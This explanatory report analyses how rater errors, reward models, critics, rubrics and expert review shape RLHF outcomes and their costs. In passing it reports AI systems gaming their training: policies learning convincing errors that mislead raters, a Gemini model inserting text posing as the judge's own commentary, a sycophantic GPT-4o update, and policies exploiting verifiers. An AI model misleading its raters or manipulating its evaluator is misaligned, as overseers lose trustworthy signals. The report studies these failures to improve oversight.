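A critic that tends to miss the same errors as raters can be much less useful than its detection rate suggests. Suppose half of all wrong outputs contain plain errors, which unaided raters approve 30% of the time, and half contain convincing errors, which they always approve. The false positive rate is then 65%, as in the earlier example. There, a critic that reported half of each kind of error lowered the rate to 36%. A critic that reports 80% of the plain errors and 20% of the convincing ones also detects half of all errors, but it lowers the rate only to 45%. Convincing errors then make up 91% of the wrong outputs that raters approve, up from 77% without a critic.

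## Whether better ratings produce more correct models

Developers use expert raters, rubrics and AI critics to get a model that gives more correct answers. This works only if the remedy makes ratings more accurate, the reward model learns from the improved ratings, and training then raises the reward by making answers more correct rather than by producing more of the errors that raters still miss. The evidence on these remedies mostly concerns the accuracy of ratings, but the later steps can fail even when ratings improve a great deal.

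### What the reward model can learn

A reward model has less information than the rater had. Suppose a chemist rejects an answer because the reaction it describes cannot run, or a programmer rejects a program after reproducing a crash that a critic pointed out. The reward model receives only the prompt, the answers and the verdict. If it cannot detect the chemical error or predict what the program does, the verdict acts as noise in its training, and its scores continue to depend on features it can detect, such as length or tone. In the QuALITY runs of Wen and colleagues, the reward model never received the passage, so even perfect ratings could have done little to train it to distinguish true arguments from false ones.

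The reward model also needs enough ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. Its scores determined which of two answers counted as better. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, proxies improved with more comparisons but not with four passes over the same ones. A developer who replaces a large crowd with a handful of experts could therefore collect too few comparisons, although the minimum may be lower for reward models built on today's language models.

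Once there are enough ratings, adding more brings only slow progress. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest proxy score, and recorded the largest gain in gold score that this method achieved. The gain closely followed

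a + b√(log M).

If the gain is proportional to √(log M), as in the theoretical model, cutting M from 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 reduces the gain by only about 10%. The exact shape is uncertain, because a curve in log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

In a further test, Aouad and colleagues added random errors to the ratings, and the gain still grew roughly with √(log M). They drew each label at random, and the better answer's chance of winning rose with its lead in gold score. This reversed 33.6% of the labels. In their theory, the same limits apply with and without this noise once there are enough comparisons.

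Although a third of the labels were wrong, the better answer still won each comparison with a probability above one half, so the errors average out over many ratings. A remedy that prevents careless slips may therefore make ratings much more accurate but improve the model little more than collecting extra ratings would. Extra ratings cannot correct errors that convince most raters, so those require a remedy that changes the majority verdict. The experiments did not test such errors, and they used neither human ratings nor full training of a policy.

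### When a higher reward makes answers worse

Gao and colleagues also measured how the gold score changes as optimisation raises the proxy score. They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Their formulas give the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one:

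best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it wears off. (This β is unrelated to the β in the reweighting formula.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Halving β doubles both the gain at the peak and how far the policy can move before the gold score starts to fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less decline.

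Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. On average, a share

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

of any increase in the proxy score is then real. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of the increase is real. Progress is slower than it looks, but it never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

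Fresh ratings can correct this kind of mistake, because raters see the overlong answers and can mark them down. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training in k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Fresh ratings do not help with errors that raters approve every time they see them.

The experiment leaves out such errors because it counted whatever the gold model preferred as better. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Real raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they want. For example, a robotic hand trained on human ratings learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The curves therefore describe a favourable case in which every rating is right, and too much training did harm even without rater error.

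Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy. The Gemini model that Kenton and colleagues trained looks like an early example, since it inserted commentary presented as the judge's own.

### Two ways to halve the false positive rate

A remedy that halves the raters' false positive rate can leave the trained model's error rate almost unchanged. In another invented example, half of the old policy's answers are right, 40% contain ordinary errors and 10% contain convincing errors. Raters approve 80% of the right answers, 35% of those with ordinary errors and all of those with convincing errors, so their false positive rate is 48%.

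One remedy lowers approval of ordinary errors to 5% but leaves approval of convincing errors unchanged. Another halves approval of both kinds. Each remedy lowers the false positive rate to 24%. The table uses the reweighting formula of Shapira and colleagues, with the share of raters who approve as the reward.

| Ratings used in training | False positive rate before training | Right answers after training, β = 3 | Right answers after training, β = 10 |
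|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 48% | 64% | 40% |
| Remedy catches only more ordinary errors | 24% | 69% | 40% |
| Remedy halves approval of both kinds | 24% | 83% | 99% |

With moderate training, the first remedy helps a little. With stronger training, it makes no visible difference, and the model's accuracy falls below its initial 50%. By then ordinary errors have nearly disappeared, with or without the remedy, so catching more of them doesn't help. Convincing errors still receive a reward of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for right answers, so training multiplies the odds of a convincing error over a right answer by e^(0.2β), or about 7.4 when β is 10.

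Accuracy also depends on how easily the policy can produce the remaining errors. If only one answer in 1,000 had contained a convincing error at the start, and the other wrong answers had contained ordinary ones, the model trained with the first remedy would be right about 98% of the time at β = 10. Much stronger optimization would still make it less accurate, because the convincing errors keep their advantage.

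A false positive rate measured on the old policy's answers averages over errors that training will mostly remove. To predict how a remedy will affect the model, a developer has to compare how often raters approve right answers with how often they approve the kind of wrong answer that gets approved most. False negatives therefore matter too. If raters approve a certain error 75% of the time and right answers 80% of the time, training reduces the error. If a strict checklist lowered approval of right answers to 70% and left approval of the error at 75%, training would reward the error more often than right answers.

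The calculation assumes that the reward stays fixed and that training reaches its ideal outcome. New ratings collected during training would change the result if raters learned to recognise the convincing errors once those errors became common.

### Training on correctness itself

Wen and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the reward contained no rating errors. They rewarded the policy only when it chose the correct answer to a passage question or wrote a program that passed every test. Raters then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

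This time the model became more correct. Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxy rewards, where the increase was 18 to 24 points. The result supports the idea that the earlier models learned to mislead raters because their rewards were flawed, not because of training as such. But this experiment used a perfect reward, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain from ratings that are better but still imperfect, especially after a reward model has learned from them imperfectly.

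Approval rose only slightly or fell, although the model had improved. In the passage task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so the model's arguments were often unconvincing. Raters therefore tended to answer "unsure", which the study did not count as approval. A developer who compared the models by approval might have preferred the one trained on the flawed reward. In programming, by contrast, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched correctness better.

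A model can learn to give correct answers without its answers becoming easier to check. Prover–verifier games train models to give answers that are easier to check. The approach dates from 2021, and OpenAI applied it to language models in 2024.

Wen and colleagues also take the increase in correctness as a sign that they implemented RLHF properly. It does suggest that their training procedure could raise whatever reward they gave it. But it isn't evidence against the main flaw that Chandna and colleagues later found, a passage missing from the reward model's input, because the oracle reward compared the answer directly with the known solution and didn't need the passage.

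Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the partial rerun by Chandna and colleagues, but none of the changes they list concerns the quality of human ratings. The gain depended on letting both the policy and the reward model read the whole story. Without the story, the policy has to guess and the reward model cannot tell a good guess from a bad one, so the rerun does not show which model's access mattered more. It does show that a developer can lose the whole benefit of good ratings by restricting what the models can read.

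### Policies trained with and without help for raters

The most direct test of a remedy is to train one policy on ratings made with it and another on ratings made without it, then compare how often each is correct. McAleese and colleagues describe this as the ideal evaluation of critic models but did not run it because of the expense. They assumed instead that ratings in which people catch more bugs would lead to a better policy.

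They also say the assumption may be wrong because critics can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent biases in the ratings may make RLHF work less well. Suppose that a critic complains about missing input checks in every short program, including those that don't need any. Only a few fussy raters would have marked such programs down on their own, but with the critic nearly all of them do, and the policy learns to add pointless checks. The ratings could still be more accurate overall if the critic also finds many real bugs.

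Experiments with AI judges offer indirect evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical training runs that differed only in the verifier, and the more accurate verifier produced the model with the higher HealthBench score. But judges who rated that model without the rubric found its answers less factually correct than before training. The rubric largely did not measure factual correctness.

Comparing trained policies on programming would require no new measure of correctness, since hidden tests can supply the gold labels. If two policies each solve about half of their test problems, a developer needs roughly 2,200 problems per policy for a three-point difference to be twice its standard error. That many problems is feasible, but this calculation covers only the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Training runs also differ by chance, so each condition would need several runs, each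 of them long.

The comparison should also follow both policies throughout training. In the invented example, the remedy that catches only ordinary errors is five points ahead of no remedy at β = 3 and level with it at β = 10. A developer would therefore conclude that the remedy works or that it does nothing, depending on whether the experiment stopped early or late.

### Expert doubts that other signals outweigh

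Good judgments can also fail to influence the model because the developer gives them too little weight. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers had doubts about the update, but the company gave more weight to other signals. More accurate testers might not have prevented the release, because some testers already had doubts.

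Even when every expert rating is right, training can favour flattery if the reward also includes feedback from users. Suppose a developer gives expert ratings a weight of w and user ratings a weight of 1 − w. If experts score a correct answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and users score the flattering one 0.2 higher, the combined reward favours the correct answer only if 0.3w is greater than 0.2(1 − w), so w must exceed 0.4. Below that weight, the flattering answer gets the higher reward.

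Chandna and colleagues think user feedback differs in an important way from paid annotators' ratings. They accept that production systems have already learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on user feedback. Expert raters, rubrics and AI critics improve the judgments of paid annotators but do not change users' preferences.

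## What each remedy costs

A developer could spend the money for any of these remedies on more ratings of the ordinary kind. To compare the options, the developer needs a common price, such as the extra cost of each additional correct label, where a label is the verdict recorded for one output. If c₀ and e₀ are the cost per label and the error rate without the remedy, and c₁ and e₁ are the same quantities with it, then

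price = (c₁ − c₀) / (e₀ − e₁).

### The price of a majority vote

The unaided raters of Jain and colleagues provide a worked case. In the first round they completed 25.2 ratings an hour, so one rating took 0.040 rater-hours and a majority vote of 5.5 ratings took 0.218. The vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. By this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, each additional correct label cost

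(0.218 − 0.040) / (0.249 − 0.194) ≈ 3.2 rater-hours.

If the appendix's figure of 84.7% for the same vote is the right one, the price falls to about 1.9 rater-hours.

Both figures are high for a task that takes a little over two minutes. If the raters' errors had been independent and the sentences equally hard, five raters would have been right about 90% of the time, and an additional correct label would have taken only about 1.1 rater-hours. Shared errors probably account for the rest of the time.

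The price per error removed also rises as errors become rarer, because the developer pays for extra ratings on every item, including those already rated correctly. The vote removed about 22% of the errors that single raters made. The table's figures for lower error rates hold only if the vote would remove the same share of errors at those rates.

| Error rate of a single rater | Rater-hours per additional correct label |
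|---|---|
| 24.9% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 5% | 16 |
| 1% | 81 |

Paying the same raters more was not clearly worth the money either. When Jain and colleagues offered a bonus, unaided raters were 68.9% accurate on the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Raters offered the bonus also seemed to work more slowly.

The price per corrected error gives slips and convincing errors equal weight, although correcting convincing errors matters far more for the trained model. Calculating it also requires gold labels, which are themselves expensive. Jain and colleagues needed 5,754 verdicts from trained fact-checkers to produce theirs.

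### Experts' pay, hours and supply

For long pieces of work, an expert's time is the main expense. In *GDPval*, experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a model's work on a given task. Patwardhan and colleagues valued this time at $86, or about $47 an hour, based on the median US wage for each occupation. They warn that the market price is probably higher, because their experts were unusually experienced. To join the project, an expert needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

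Making a product took 404 minutes on average, and judging one took about a quarter as long. OpenAI generated three products per task from each model and had three experts judge each product, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model for the 220 tasks. At $47 for an hour's work on each comparison, the judging would cost about $93,000 per model, and the average comparison took longer than an hour.

Training needs more comparisons than this. The reward models that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. At $86 each, 2,000 would cost $172,000, and 30,000 would cost about $2.6 million. Most prompts are much quicker to judge than a *GDPval* task, so these figures are near the upper end of the range.

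Whether experts are worth their wage depends mostly on how many errors they remove. In the illustrative conversion of the *GPQA* scores, a specialist misjudges 23.5% of answers and an outsider 44%, if half the answers are correct. If a specialist costs $100 an hour, an outsider costs $15, and both take half an hour, the specialist adds $42.50 to the cost of each label, and each additional correct label costs about $207. If a specialist and a careful lay rater each check an everyday claim in five minutes at the same wages, and the specialist is only two percentage points more accurate, the specialist adds about $7 per label, but each additional correct label costs about $350.

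Developers cannot always get experts when they need them, even if they can pay. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes the market from a practitioner's point of view. Companies that supply raters are short of people and favour large or famous customers. Developers have to book raters in high-demand fields, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. A small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers ratings in weekly batches over six weeks. The first batches are partly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. If a third of all the ratings are unusable, each usable one costs 50% more than its nominal price.

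Besides the expense of wages, slow expert reviews can make ratings less useful, because ratings help most when they concern outputs of the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert warns that ratings often go stale if they don't fit into a training pipeline immediately, so a developer can't build up a large stock of expert ratings in advance. His account rests on experience rather than measurement.

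### Writing rubrics and running verifiers

With a rubric, people do most of the work before anyone judges an answer. The 182 professionals who worked with Akyürek and colleagues wrote more than 19,000 criteria, or about 100 each. HealthBench involved 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The average was about 185 criteria and 19 conversations per physician.

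These counts do not show how long the work took. If an expert takes two hours to write a rubric and a second expert takes one hour to review it, each rubric costs $141 at $47 an hour. At that rate, human-written rubrics for the 12,519 medical prompts on which Mahmoud and colleagues trained would have cost about $1.8 million. This helps explain why developers let models write most of their training rubrics, even though experts know more about what a good answer should leave out.

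The $141 rubric saves money only if it is used to judge several answers. If an expert takes an hour to judge an answer without a rubric, and a rater on the same wage takes 15 minutes with one, the rubric saves 45 minutes per answer. Four answers then make up for the three hours spent writing and reviewing it. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy wrote 80 answers to each prompt, so a human-written rubric would have cost about $1.76 per answer.

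The verifier, which has to judge all those answers, adds to the cost. Mahmoud and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as "substantially more expensive" to run than GPT-4o-mini, and give this as one reason why cheap verifiers remain common. A training run produced about a million answers, so each extra cent per answer adds $10,000 to a run. That is a large sum for a university group but small compared with the cost of having experts write the rubrics. The better verifier corrected about 16 verdicts in every 100 in science and 9 in medicine, so if every verdict cost the same, each correction in science would cost little more than half as much as one in medicine.

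A developer has to pay for further judgments to find out whether the policy is exploiting the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with three calls to leading models for each criterion. With 300 test prompts and about 26 criteria per prompt, that comes to about 23,400 calls at each checkpoint, or about 420,000 over 450 training steps with a checkpoint every 25 steps. Their cheaper stopping signal needs no outside judge, only ten answers from the policy to each of the 300 prompts.

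Neither check updates the rubrics when the policy learns a new way to satisfy them. If experts spent half an hour rereading each of the 12,519 rubrics, one round of revision would cost about $294,000. A developer could reduce this cost by having them reread only the rubrics for prompts where judges with the rubric disagree with judges without it, but this would miss faults that both groups overlook.

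### Rater time with a critic

A critic saves time if raters read its comments instead of searching the output, and adds time if they do both. In the summary experiment of Saunders and colleagues, raters took only slightly longer with help, mainly because they wrote more critiques. They edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they adopted, so most of the extra critiques took a click and little typing. With help, they also found the planted fault 18 points more often. Training the critic and generating eight suggestions per summary still cost money.

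The fact-checking assistant of Jain and colleagues slowed raters down. On the same sentences, every form of help increased the average time per rating, and search results alone increased it most. Raters in the first round completed 25.2 ratings an hour, while those who saw search results and evidence in a later round completed 14.8. This comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because the later raters judged only sentences on which the AI had been less confident. But harder sentences are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because four groups in the last round, three of them with help, averaged only 13.0 ratings an hour on the full set of sentences.

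Even so, evidence took little extra rater time while it improved accuracy. If unaided raters would have managed 25.2 ratings an hour on the hard sentences too, an assumption that counts against evidence, then evidence adds 0.028 rater-hours per rating. If it raises accuracy by 6 points, each additional correct label takes about half a rater-hour, or 0.7 rater-hours if the true gain was 4 points, compared with 3.2 for the majority vote. Once raters had more practice, however, evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate, so the developer would have been paying for slower ratings with little or no gain in accuracy.

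The calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI, which made 50 attempts to judge one sentence, each with separate web searches. If an attempt costs one cent, judging the sentence costs $0.50. That is nearly as much as a human rating, which costs about $0.60 if the rater earns $15 an hour and completes 25.2 ratings in that time.

Code takes far longer to review than single sentences. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, more than five times as long as Wen and colleagues' raters spent on a program. At $47 an hour, a critique costs about $39, and even the 28 critiques that CriticGPT's search generates probably cost much less than that. Developing CriticGPT cost more, because contractors spent several months inserting bugs and comparing critiques.

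CriticGPT can also save time when contractors recheck answers that a first rater approved. For each rating they lowered, contractors reviewed about four answers that CriticGPT had flagged, or 17 unselected ones. At 50 minutes per review, that is 3.5 hours for flagged answers and 14 hours for unselected ones.

As the policy improves, raters spend a larger share of their checking time on the critic's false alarms. For example, a critic might flag 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones, and a rater might need ten minutes to check each flagged output. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the critic flags 400 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones, and the rater spends 12.5 minutes per error found. If only 5% are wrong, the same critic flags 40 wrong outputs and 190 correct ones, and the rater spends almost an hour per error found, most of it on false alarms.

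### When output grows faster than review

The calculations so far assume that a developer who pays for more review can get it, which software companies have found is not always true. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

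Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

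Given these shares, the number of pull requests with a human review rose about 2.4-fold, while the number without one rose about ninefold, because the total tripled and the unreviewed share nearly tripled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved without comment roughly twice as often. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and most of the extra work was approved without comment.

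Reviews also took longer. After a developer began using AI, the average review time for that developer's pull requests rose by about 12%.

The extra approvals did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that these measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, since it did not limit its engineers' use of AI tools, and the engineers chose when to start using them.

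Public projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller gap in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. AI-written code can also take people more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code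 than for human-written code.

Paid raters differ from these engineers, who review code alongside their other work. But a policy can also produce answers faster than a developer can recruit experts to judge them, and raters with a daily quota have the same reason to approve answers without reading them closely. A budget that assumes 50 careful minutes per program will be wrong if raters have so many programs to review that they can spend only ten minutes on each.

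### Sending only the doubtful cases to experts

When expert time is scarce, a developer can reserve it for the outputs on which the AI rater is unsure. Let C be the cost of an expert's verdict, and let h and m be the accuracy of the expert and the AI on the items that go to the expert. Each additional correct label then costs

C / (h − m),

however many items the developer sends. Routing pays as long as a correct label is worth more than this.

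In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters took a combined 0.218 rater-hours to judge each sentence. On the 280 uncertain sentences, their majority votes were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI's verdicts, so each additional correct verdict took about 2.0 rater-hours. Judging those 280 sentences took about 61 rater-hours in total. Judging all 1,918 sentences took about 419 rater-hours, and across the full set the majority votes were less accurate than the AI's verdicts.

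The same formula shows why a developer would hesitate to check confident verdicts. The AI was right on 60.5% of the uncertain sentences and about 92% of the others. If an expert charges $20 per sentence and is right 95% of the time on both kinds, each additional correct label costs about $58 on the uncertain sentences and about $750 on the rest.

But slightly more than half of the AI's errors were among its confident verdicts, where no person would see them. A random check is the cheapest protection. For $6,000, experts could judge 300 of the sentences the AI was confident about, enough to estimate its error rate on such sentences to within about three percentage points. This would correct few of the errors directly, but the developer could use the results to check whether the threshold for sending items to people is still right.

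The random check matters more during training, because the policy may learn to write false statements that the AI rater accepts with high confidence. Fewer items would then fall below the threshold, and the developer would spend less on experts. Without the check, the developer would mistake the lower spending for a saving.
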